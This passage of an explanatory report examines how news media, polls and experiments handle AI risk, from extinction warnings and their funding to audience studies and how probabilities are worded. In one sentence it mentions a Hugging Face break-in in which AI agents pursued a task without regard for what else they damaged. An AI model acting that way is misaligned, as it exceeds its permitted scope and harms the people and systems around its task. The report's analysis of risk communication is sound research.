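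The broadest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a preprint by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They analysed the full text of 42,853 English-language news articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan clinics' assistant, to identify effects of AI in each article, summarise the harmful ones and sort them into categories. GPT-4o identified at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

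About half of those articles (50.6%) mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or faked political messages. About a third (32.9%) mentioned legal harms such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk came up in 7.2%, and environmental damage in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

The 7.2% is a share of the articles that mention some harm. The share of all 42,853 articles is less than 3%. If one news article in ten mentions AI, as Simon found for a later period, then very roughly three in every thousand news articles raised the subject, so any complaint in those years that the media talked only about extinction was wrong.

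The exact percentages are uncertain. Allaham and his colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. When two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand, they found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate could noticeably change the percentage for a category as small as existential risk. That category also includes loss of control that leads to war, which might be catastrophic without being existential.

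News coverage of AI risks also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that countries differed in how often their news covered each kind of AI risk, except privacy and security.

### Good news and bad news

News coverage of AI has long included both fear and hope. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an older study that found growing worry about losing control of AI, along with hope for better healthcare, in 30 years of New York Times articles.

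Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 peer-reviewed studies and found that most coverage was positive, speculative and focused on business. An earlier review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reached a similar conclusion. The tone became more critical after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger and related subjects, such as crime and weapons, in 37.7% of AI articles before the release and 44.8% afterwards. Some of that language was not about AI, since only about half of the phrases about risky situations mentioned it.

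Later studies still find more positive than negative coverage of AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, measured the tone of headlines. Carma, a media analysis company, examined articles from 500 outlets, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. People read and classified every article for Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026).

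| Source | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Middle East AI News, on Carma's study | 12,000 articles | 2025 | 57% positive |
| Constructive Institute | 498 Danish articles on AI in companies | 2025 | 47% positive, 32% neutral |

Not every study agrees. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines around the world in which most were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. The results probably differ partly because researchers choose different outlets and measure mood in different ways. A headline about Nvidia's rising share price sounds positive, but it isn't evidence that AI has done any good. One about software that finds deadly tumours might score as negative because of the word "deadly".

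In judging what the public learns, it matters more whether a benefit has been delivered or only promised, but these studies rarely separate the two. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students classify 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. But the students counted benefits the same way whether articles presented them as possible or certain, so the results would not distinguish a measured fall in missed cancers from a prediction that AI will cure cancer. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

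Vicsek and her colleagues also recorded whom the journalists quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies leaned towards drawbacks, though there were only 32 such articles. The sources may not have caused the difference, since a journalist who already plans a critical article will look for critical people to quote.

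*The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) studied 365 articles from 1980 to 2019 and found that medical stories tended to present AI as better than human experts. The Swedish screening trial tested a radiologist working with software, so a reader used to stories about machines beating doctors could easily misunderstand its result.

*Less hype, more drama*, a study by researchers from Manchester and Groningen, compared how three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil covered AI between 2020 and 2023. It found less hype than critics had claimed, but all three newspapers treated AI's spread as unavoidable and compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies. People who believe that nobody can stop or slow AI also have no reason to ask whether waiting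 a few years would make it safer.

### A statement of 22 words

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the much shorter statement that Altman and Hendrycks signed. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

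The statement is short because its signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. *Q&A* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that Hendrycks, who directs the center, thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign and report. Journalists had famous names and a comparison with nuclear war, but no probability, date or explanation of how AI would kill anyone.

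Critics responded within days. The linguist Emily Bender compared the signatories to villains in the cartoon Scooby-Doo, who frighten people with a fake monster to hide what they are really doing. She thought the signatories wanted to distract the public from data theft, energy use and biased systems. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the warnings would be useful if they made governments take AI's dangers seriously. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded his magazine in 1945, so people have sincerely warned before about something they helped to build.

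### How a warning became a date

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, supported him and estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within the next ten years at more than 10%.

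These are quite different claims. Coxon's sentence is about other people's belief that something *could* happen by a deadline. It gives no probability, so someone who put the chance at 1% could agree with it. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a ten-year period that runs until 2036.

Some accounts combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability, which produced a much more alarming claim than either original. The Irish Times asked why anyone should save for a pension when there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. It attributed "that specific forecast" to a whistleblower at Anthropic, a description that fits Coxon better than Hubinger.

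The article was more careful after its opening. It reported the superforecasters' 0.38% and an interview with Carissa Véliz, who stressed that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's wishes influence them. But many people see only the headline, which included the 10% and the year 2030.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) argues that predicting extinction by 2030 takes more than predicting that AI will have dangerous abilities by then. Someone would also have to use such systems, and the systems would have to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone, all before the deadline. Each step needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro wants editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to explain near the top of an article whether a claim rests on an experiment, a forecast or an imagined scenario.

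Journalists could also have asked how Coxon knew what the people building AI believe. He had worked at two leading companies and must have talked to many of them. But the surveys of AI researchers can't show whether the belief was common at those companies or limited to his circle of colleagues, so outsiders had no good way to check.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains more broadly that journalists hardly examined where such claims came from because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. He describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." A better question would have been how anyone could arrive at such a number.

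Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on everything the forecast involves. An Anthropic researcher may well know things about models' behaviour and the company's precautions that no outsider can, but has no special knowledge of how governments would react to an attack or whether a disease could reach every inhabited island.

The Irish Times published two more opinion pieces on the subject within days of the pension article. One of them, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), is about the coverage itself and ran under the line "Media coverage of the AI debate leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

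### AI beside asteroids and pandemics

Some journalists tried to help readers by comparing AI with other dangers. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Broad and Metz (2026) wrote *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, a New York Times article that compares AI with asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told them that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For example, people worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous.

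That comparison works because investigators have counted deaths on roads and in the air for decades, so we know that a fear of flying is out of proportion to the risk. Nobody has a similar count for AI, so knowing that AI is new and frightening doesn't let us judge whether people fear it too much.

Broad and Metz report NASA's estimate that the chance of an asteroid endangering human existence this century is essentially zero. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, so this is one of the best-supported numbers in the subject. For pandemics, they cite Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over 100 years at one in 30. They introduce this as a threat that scientists consider "low, if not zero", which is an odd way to describe a 3% chance of existential catastrophe.

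An article about how AI compares with other dangers gave Ord's estimate for the other danger, yet left out his estimate for AI, which comes from the same book. His estimate for AI is one in ten, three times as high. Readers might reasonably distrust both figures, since both are one philosopher's judgement.

The article also repeats a claim that a single gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life, but nobody could deliver a lethal dose to eight billion people. RAND's researchers found that almost any disease would leave survivors. Critics often complain that AI warnings skip from a dangerous ability to the death of everyone, and the anthrax claim has the same gap.

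Broad and Metz quote more sceptics than worriers. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, was far more worried about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI doing so. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, objected that people who have believed in the danger for over a decade now interpret every event as confirmation. Both views deserve a hearing, but the article should have included a figure with its statement that "many" top researchers find the fears overblown. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly two-fifths to a half of the researchers, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction a chance of at least 10%.

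Only half a sentence covers AI's benefits, and it calls the technology "a great advance in human achievement". A reader would learn more from one measured result, such as Waymo's injury rate.

### A book, a film and an official report

Longer works have room to cover both benefits and catastrophe, but not all do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is almost entirely about catastrophe. If its thesis is right, there is nothing to weigh, because no one would be alive to use new medicines. A reader who thinks the thesis has a one-in-ten chance of being right still has to decide how much the benefits are worth if it is wrong, and the book gives little help with that.

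Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* says Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller. Singal, a journalist who describes himself as "pretty worried" but unsure what should be done, thinks the Hugging Face break-in was a small example of the kind of accident Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because the agents pursued a task without caring what else they damaged. Ball calls the pair's view of superintelligence "terrified (and some say terrifying)". The two writers' reactions differ partly because Singal judges the warning mainly by recent events, while Ball is more interested in who shaped the story and why people find it so easy to believe.

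An Irish Times article about pensions joked about robots "lasering us to death through our devices", an image that comes more from science fiction films like *The Terminator* than from anything Yudkowsky and Soares argue. They argue that AI could kill people without using robots or hating anyone, so someone who dismisses the danger because killer robots are silly hasn't addressed their argument.

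The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) gives hope far more time than the book does, which is fairer. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell and was about to become a father, interviewed people who fear extinction, people who expect AI to solve humanity's greatest problems, and heads of AI companies. But a film that sets fears of extinction against hopes of abundance mostly compares one forecast with another. It can easily leave out the benefits already measured and the harms already recorded, which are less dramatic.

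The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is a scientific assessment of AI's risks, so readers shouldn't expect a full account of the benefits. It covers many risks besides extinction. Davila Montenegro notes that it documents fraud, sexual images made without consent and unreliable systems. The report describes wide disagreement about loss of control and important gaps in the evidence, but says preparations may have to begin early.

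What the public hears about such a report depends on who passes it on. Davila Montenegro used it to argue that nobody has established a deadline for extinction. Axios cited its judgement that present systems can't cause a loss of control, in an article headlined "Here's how AI could kill us all". Both used the report accurately, but people who saw only the Axios headline would not know that the article included this judgement.

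### The charge that warnings are advertising

Coxon expected people to doubt his motives and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and warnings that AI could end civilisation make it sound that powerful.

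In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) likewise argues that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry raise capital. Ball argues that the companies gain authority as well as money. If only a few brilliant men can understand AI, and their brilliance makes it dangerous, everyone else has to let them define the problem.

The charge of marketing fits some people much better than others. Amodei and Altman run companies that gain from seeming powerful, which may explain why those companies repeat the warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Coxon quit before his equity in Anthropic had vested, NDTV reported. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit institute that sells no AI. Ball himself points out that Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so the warning didn't originate as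 marketing.

People without an AI product to sell can still gain money or attention from a warning. Authors sell books, and campaign groups need donations. Sceptics can gain too. The Irish Times interviewed Véliz because she had just written a book about prediction. Singal points out that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and has urged people not to panic, would lose more than almost anyone if governments limited AI.

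Some of Serazio's own evidence counts against the simplest version of the charge. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies therefore seem to prefer selling convenience when they pay for a message and control every word. Fear might still impress investors, who are not the main audience for such commercials, and Serazio doesn't claim that it wins over ordinary customers.

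Readers could learn more from what a warning costs the company that gives it. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, which means giving up sales. Even this decision is ambiguous, since calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also a way to boast about it. Tests by outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are better evidence because they don't depend on the company's motives.

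A claim can be true even if the person making it gains from being believed. A man who sells burglar alarms may be right that there have been many burglaries in the street, and his customers can check with the police. No such records exist for extinction by AI, so people have to rely more on the speaker's judgement, which makes it more important to know what the speaker stands to gain.

Véliz is more concerned about who bears the risk than about who profits from the warning. She compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's money. She also suspects that some executives feel safer than they are because of their fortunes and bunkers. If she is right, an executive could sincerely believe in a 10% risk and keep developing AI anyway.

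### Who pays for the messages

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists have paid too little attention to who funds warnings about AI. It names three billionaires or former billionaires as the main funders: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom an American court later convicted of fraud. It says they are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

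The criticism is partly fair. Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of Moskovitz's money, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and worried participants. But the funders' interests are mixed, because all three men also invested in Anthropic in its early years and so had money in the industry they were funding warnings about.

Some of this money reaches the media directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, pays for reporters to work in newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023, has funded people who make online videos about AI's dangers. Donors who believe the public underestimates the risk of catastrophe have an obvious reason to fund this work. A reporter on such a grant may be independent, but editors should still tell readers about the grant.

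The industry spends heavily on the opposite message, through the television commercials and through Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI. Investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into the fund. Companies also get a lot of free, favourable publicity. In Carma's study, chief executives were the most visible commentators in AI coverage and the most consistently positive.

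People know that somebody paid for a commercial, but they are much less likely to know who pays a reporter's salary or that a hopeful article relied on a single company's chief executive. Singal at least tells his readers that he gives money to effective altruism and knows some of the people he is defending, so they can take that into account.

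## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

People who read an article about AI's dangers already have opinions about them. Polls show roughly what those opinions are, and experiments can test how much a headline, slogan or talk changes them. Researchers have run only a few such experiments on AI, so some of the evidence has to come from older research on warnings about disease, crime and climate.

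### What Americans already believe

In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%).

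Two weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a figure more than twice as high. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might call that a low risk and still be somewhat concerned about it. But an editor writing a headline about fear of extinction could truthfully use either "one in three" or "three in four", and the choice would give readers very different impressions of public opinion.

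In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

Americans had modest hopes for AI. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many new jobs. The Pulse of NH lists no possible benefits in medicine or road safety, where some of AI's benefits have been measured best. Americans seem more hopeful when asked about science. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found them optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

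More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When a Quinnipiac poll offered several options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

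Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

All these polls followed a month of alarming news, which may have raised the figures. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. It was 53% in late September, about the same as Quinnipiac had found in March.

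### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics fear that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already does. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race one another, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that the idea also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

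Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls tech executives' doomsaying "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious because their September warnings came just as Americans of different parties were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors think predictions of disaster can also hide AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists identify high-risk patients. Jecker adds in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry never have to worry about a biased program refusing them a loan or a job. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna complain in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics with heavy industry funding.

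*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the causal steps that these arguments depend on. For instance, warnings of extinction would have to increase investment, and that investment would have to draw attention away from present harms. Executives might be prominent in debates about AI even if no one talked about extinction. The paper also notes that AI companies' recent announcements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which doesn't fit well with a plan to talk only about the distant future.

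Warnings about extinction could distract individual readers by making them care less about biased software. They could also distract a parliament, which might spend its time on extinction and never address biased software. Researchers can test the effect on readers in an ordinary experiment, but the effect on parliaments is much harder to test.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 British and the rest American. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, either about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and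 misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, which made it harder to pick out only the results they liked afterwards. With that many hypotheses, a few differences will look real by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

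The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from those of people who had read none.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
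| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the differences for immediate harm are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in experiment 2. Experiment 3 is a reason to discount that fall, because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and showed no similar effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The p-value of 0.051 in experiment 2 is too close to 0.05 to be a good reason for dismissing the fall.

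The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so they didn't cause panic either.

Participants in experiment 3 thought existential harm was much less likely than immediate harm, but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd if taken literally, because it is hard to think of anything with a greater impact than the end of humanity. Perhaps people who didn't believe in the outcome never imagined it. The title of the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, therefore reflects how likely people thought the outcomes were, not how bad.

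Participants saw the headlines once and answered in the same survey, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as highly worrying, whereas a front page has room for only a few stories. Emma Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

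Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks the political version is wrong too, because campaigners on present harms and on extinction have often helped each other's causes since the 2023 US executive order on AI. This is one well-informed observer's impression, and a count of parliamentary hours or research grants would be better evidence. Jecker's claim about AI's benefits is also unresolved, since the published analysis concentrates on harms.

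### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

Extinction warnings may not be useful even if they do no harm to other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

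The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 different sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. In total, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message with 1,200 "most compelling" picks and 500 "least compelling" picks out of 3,500 appearances scores 0.2. A message with equal numbers of each scores zero.

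The method prevents people from giving every message a high score, as they often do on ordinary scales. But its scores show only how the 18 messages compare with each other, not whether any of them has an effect. The lowest-scoring message could still prompt many people to write to their representatives, so Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their method allows when they conclude that abstract risks fail to mobilise the general public.

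Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographic groups.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written on a theme. Mental health would have averaged zero without one message that did very badly, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A better or worse sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

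Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This counts against the idea that people respond only to dangers they know from their own lives, since few Americans have personal experience of such weapons. Many may find it easier to picture a weapon than a machine that takes over the world.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said would move them, without requiring anyone to sign or write anything. Their focus groups are also a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

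The test also didn't measure whether a message left anyone better informed, so an exaggerated or even false message could have won. The paper recommends using the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It notes that after the coverage of Adam Raine's suicide, people may think such deaths are more common than they are. That mistaken impression gives a campaigner a reason to use the story, but a reporter would want to correct it.

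Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which has looked for the groups most likely to act on AI's risks. They take extinction seriously and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also protect against larger disasters. They admit that such campaigns might achieve only age limits on chatbots. Their interest in regulation is a reason to look closely at how they wrote the messages, though a group that worries about extinction had no obvious motive to make extinction come last.

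### A talk at Harvard

An hour-long event might influence an audience more than a slogan does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

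Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, mostly reflects the form of the question. People had to choose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move in large jumps. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

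Answers rose most among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher answer afterwards, none gave a lower one, and their average rose by 12 points. The average among the 32 who had heard or read a great deal rose by three points. None of the ten who described themselves as experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one, but ten people are too few to show that experts in general would resist the argument.

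People who choose to spend an evening with this book are not typical, and their average estimate was already ten times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 to a similar question without the condition about companies. The survey also had no control group. If another 89 people had listened to a sceptic for an hour and their average had fallen by six points, the Harvard result would mainly show that audiences tend to move towards whoever is speaking. Some people may also have guessed what answer the organisers hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker co-wrote the paper, which discloses his role.

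Confidence also rose, with the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise as greater clarity, but it isn't clearly a sign that people had learned something. Experts disagree so widely on the question that an hour's introduction could reasonably leave a newcomer less sure than before.

### Informing, persuading and mobilising

A communicator may want to inform people, persuade them or get them to act, and a message that does one of these may fail at the others. For example, an article might report that the median AI expert in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A researcher could test whether the article informed readers by asking them a week later what the figure was, who gave it and how reliable it is. None of the three AI studies tested anything like this.

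The Harvard survey measured persuasion, meaning whether people's beliefs changed. Most of the headline experiments did too, although they weren't intended to persuade anyone. The message test was about mobilisation.

The aims can conflict. Someone who arrived at the Harvard event with an estimate of 50% might lower it after learning what AI researchers had answered. A journalist could consider that a success, since the person now knows more about expert opinion, while a campaigner might consider it a failure. A writer who borrows advice from the message test should first decide whether she is writing a news report or an appeal.

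### When dread hides the odds

Warning people about a catastrophe is difficult partly because they may give little thought to how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

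Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to react to a bad outcome with little regard for how likely it is, and he thinks it happens when the outcome arouses strong emotion. Peter McGraw and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2010. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no obvious way to multiply an electric shock by 1%, so they respond mainly to the outcome itself. On either account, readers who find extinction terrifying may react in much the same way to a 0.38% risk and a 3% risk, although the second is about eight times the first.

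That would make it easy to frighten people with a tiny risk, but the small effects in the headline experiments suggest that a frightening outcome isn't enough if people don't find it believable. In that case, the same insensitivity to probability could lead them to ignore the danger altogether. Someone who thinks of extinction as science fiction may not react to an increase in its probability from 0.1% to 5%.

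### One risk in three forms

How a writer expresses a probability also affects what readers understand. The 3% from the tournament could appear in an article in any of these forms:

| Form | Sentence | What readers may take from it |
|---|---|---|
| words | "AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity by 2100." | anything from almost impossible to a substantial chance |
| percentage | "There is a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100." | a small, precise-looking number, perhaps 3% of something else |
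| frequency | "Of 100 worlds like ours, AI would wipe out humanity in three by 2100." | a more vivid danger, but one based on imaginary worlds |

The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10%, so 3% qualifies. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and found that they understood such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers were closer to the panel's definitions when the sentence gave a numerical range beside the words.

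Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also interpreted the same probability phrase as a higher number when it described a more severe event. So people may take "very unlikely" to mean a larger chance for extinction than for a light shower. The choice of phrase can also affect what people recommend. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much readier to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose effect was "quite uncertain", though they took both phrases to mean roughly the same probability.

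A percentage avoids most of that ambiguity, but readers may not know what it is a percentage of. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a 30% chance of rain meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Someone could similarly take a 3% chance of extinction to mean that 3% of people will die. That would mean about 240 million certain deaths, rather than a 3% chance that everyone dies and a 97% chance that nobody dies this way.

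Stating a risk as a frequency often makes it feel more real. In a 2000 experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient described as having a 20% likelihood of becoming violent. When told instead that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, probably because this version made them picture the violent patients. Large numbers can mislead in the same way, so "300 of 10,000 worlds" may sound worse than the equivalent "3 of 100".

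Expressing the risk as a number of worlds may make an opinion look like an observation, because nobody can count worlds, whereas the frequency given to the patients refers to people somebody could count. The clearest short version probably combines words, a number, a date and a source, such as "In 2022 the typical AI expert in one forecasting tournament thought it very unlikely, about a 3% chance, that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100." This sentence is clumsy, but leaving out any of these parts would make a misunderstanding more likely.

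### What admitting uncertainty costs

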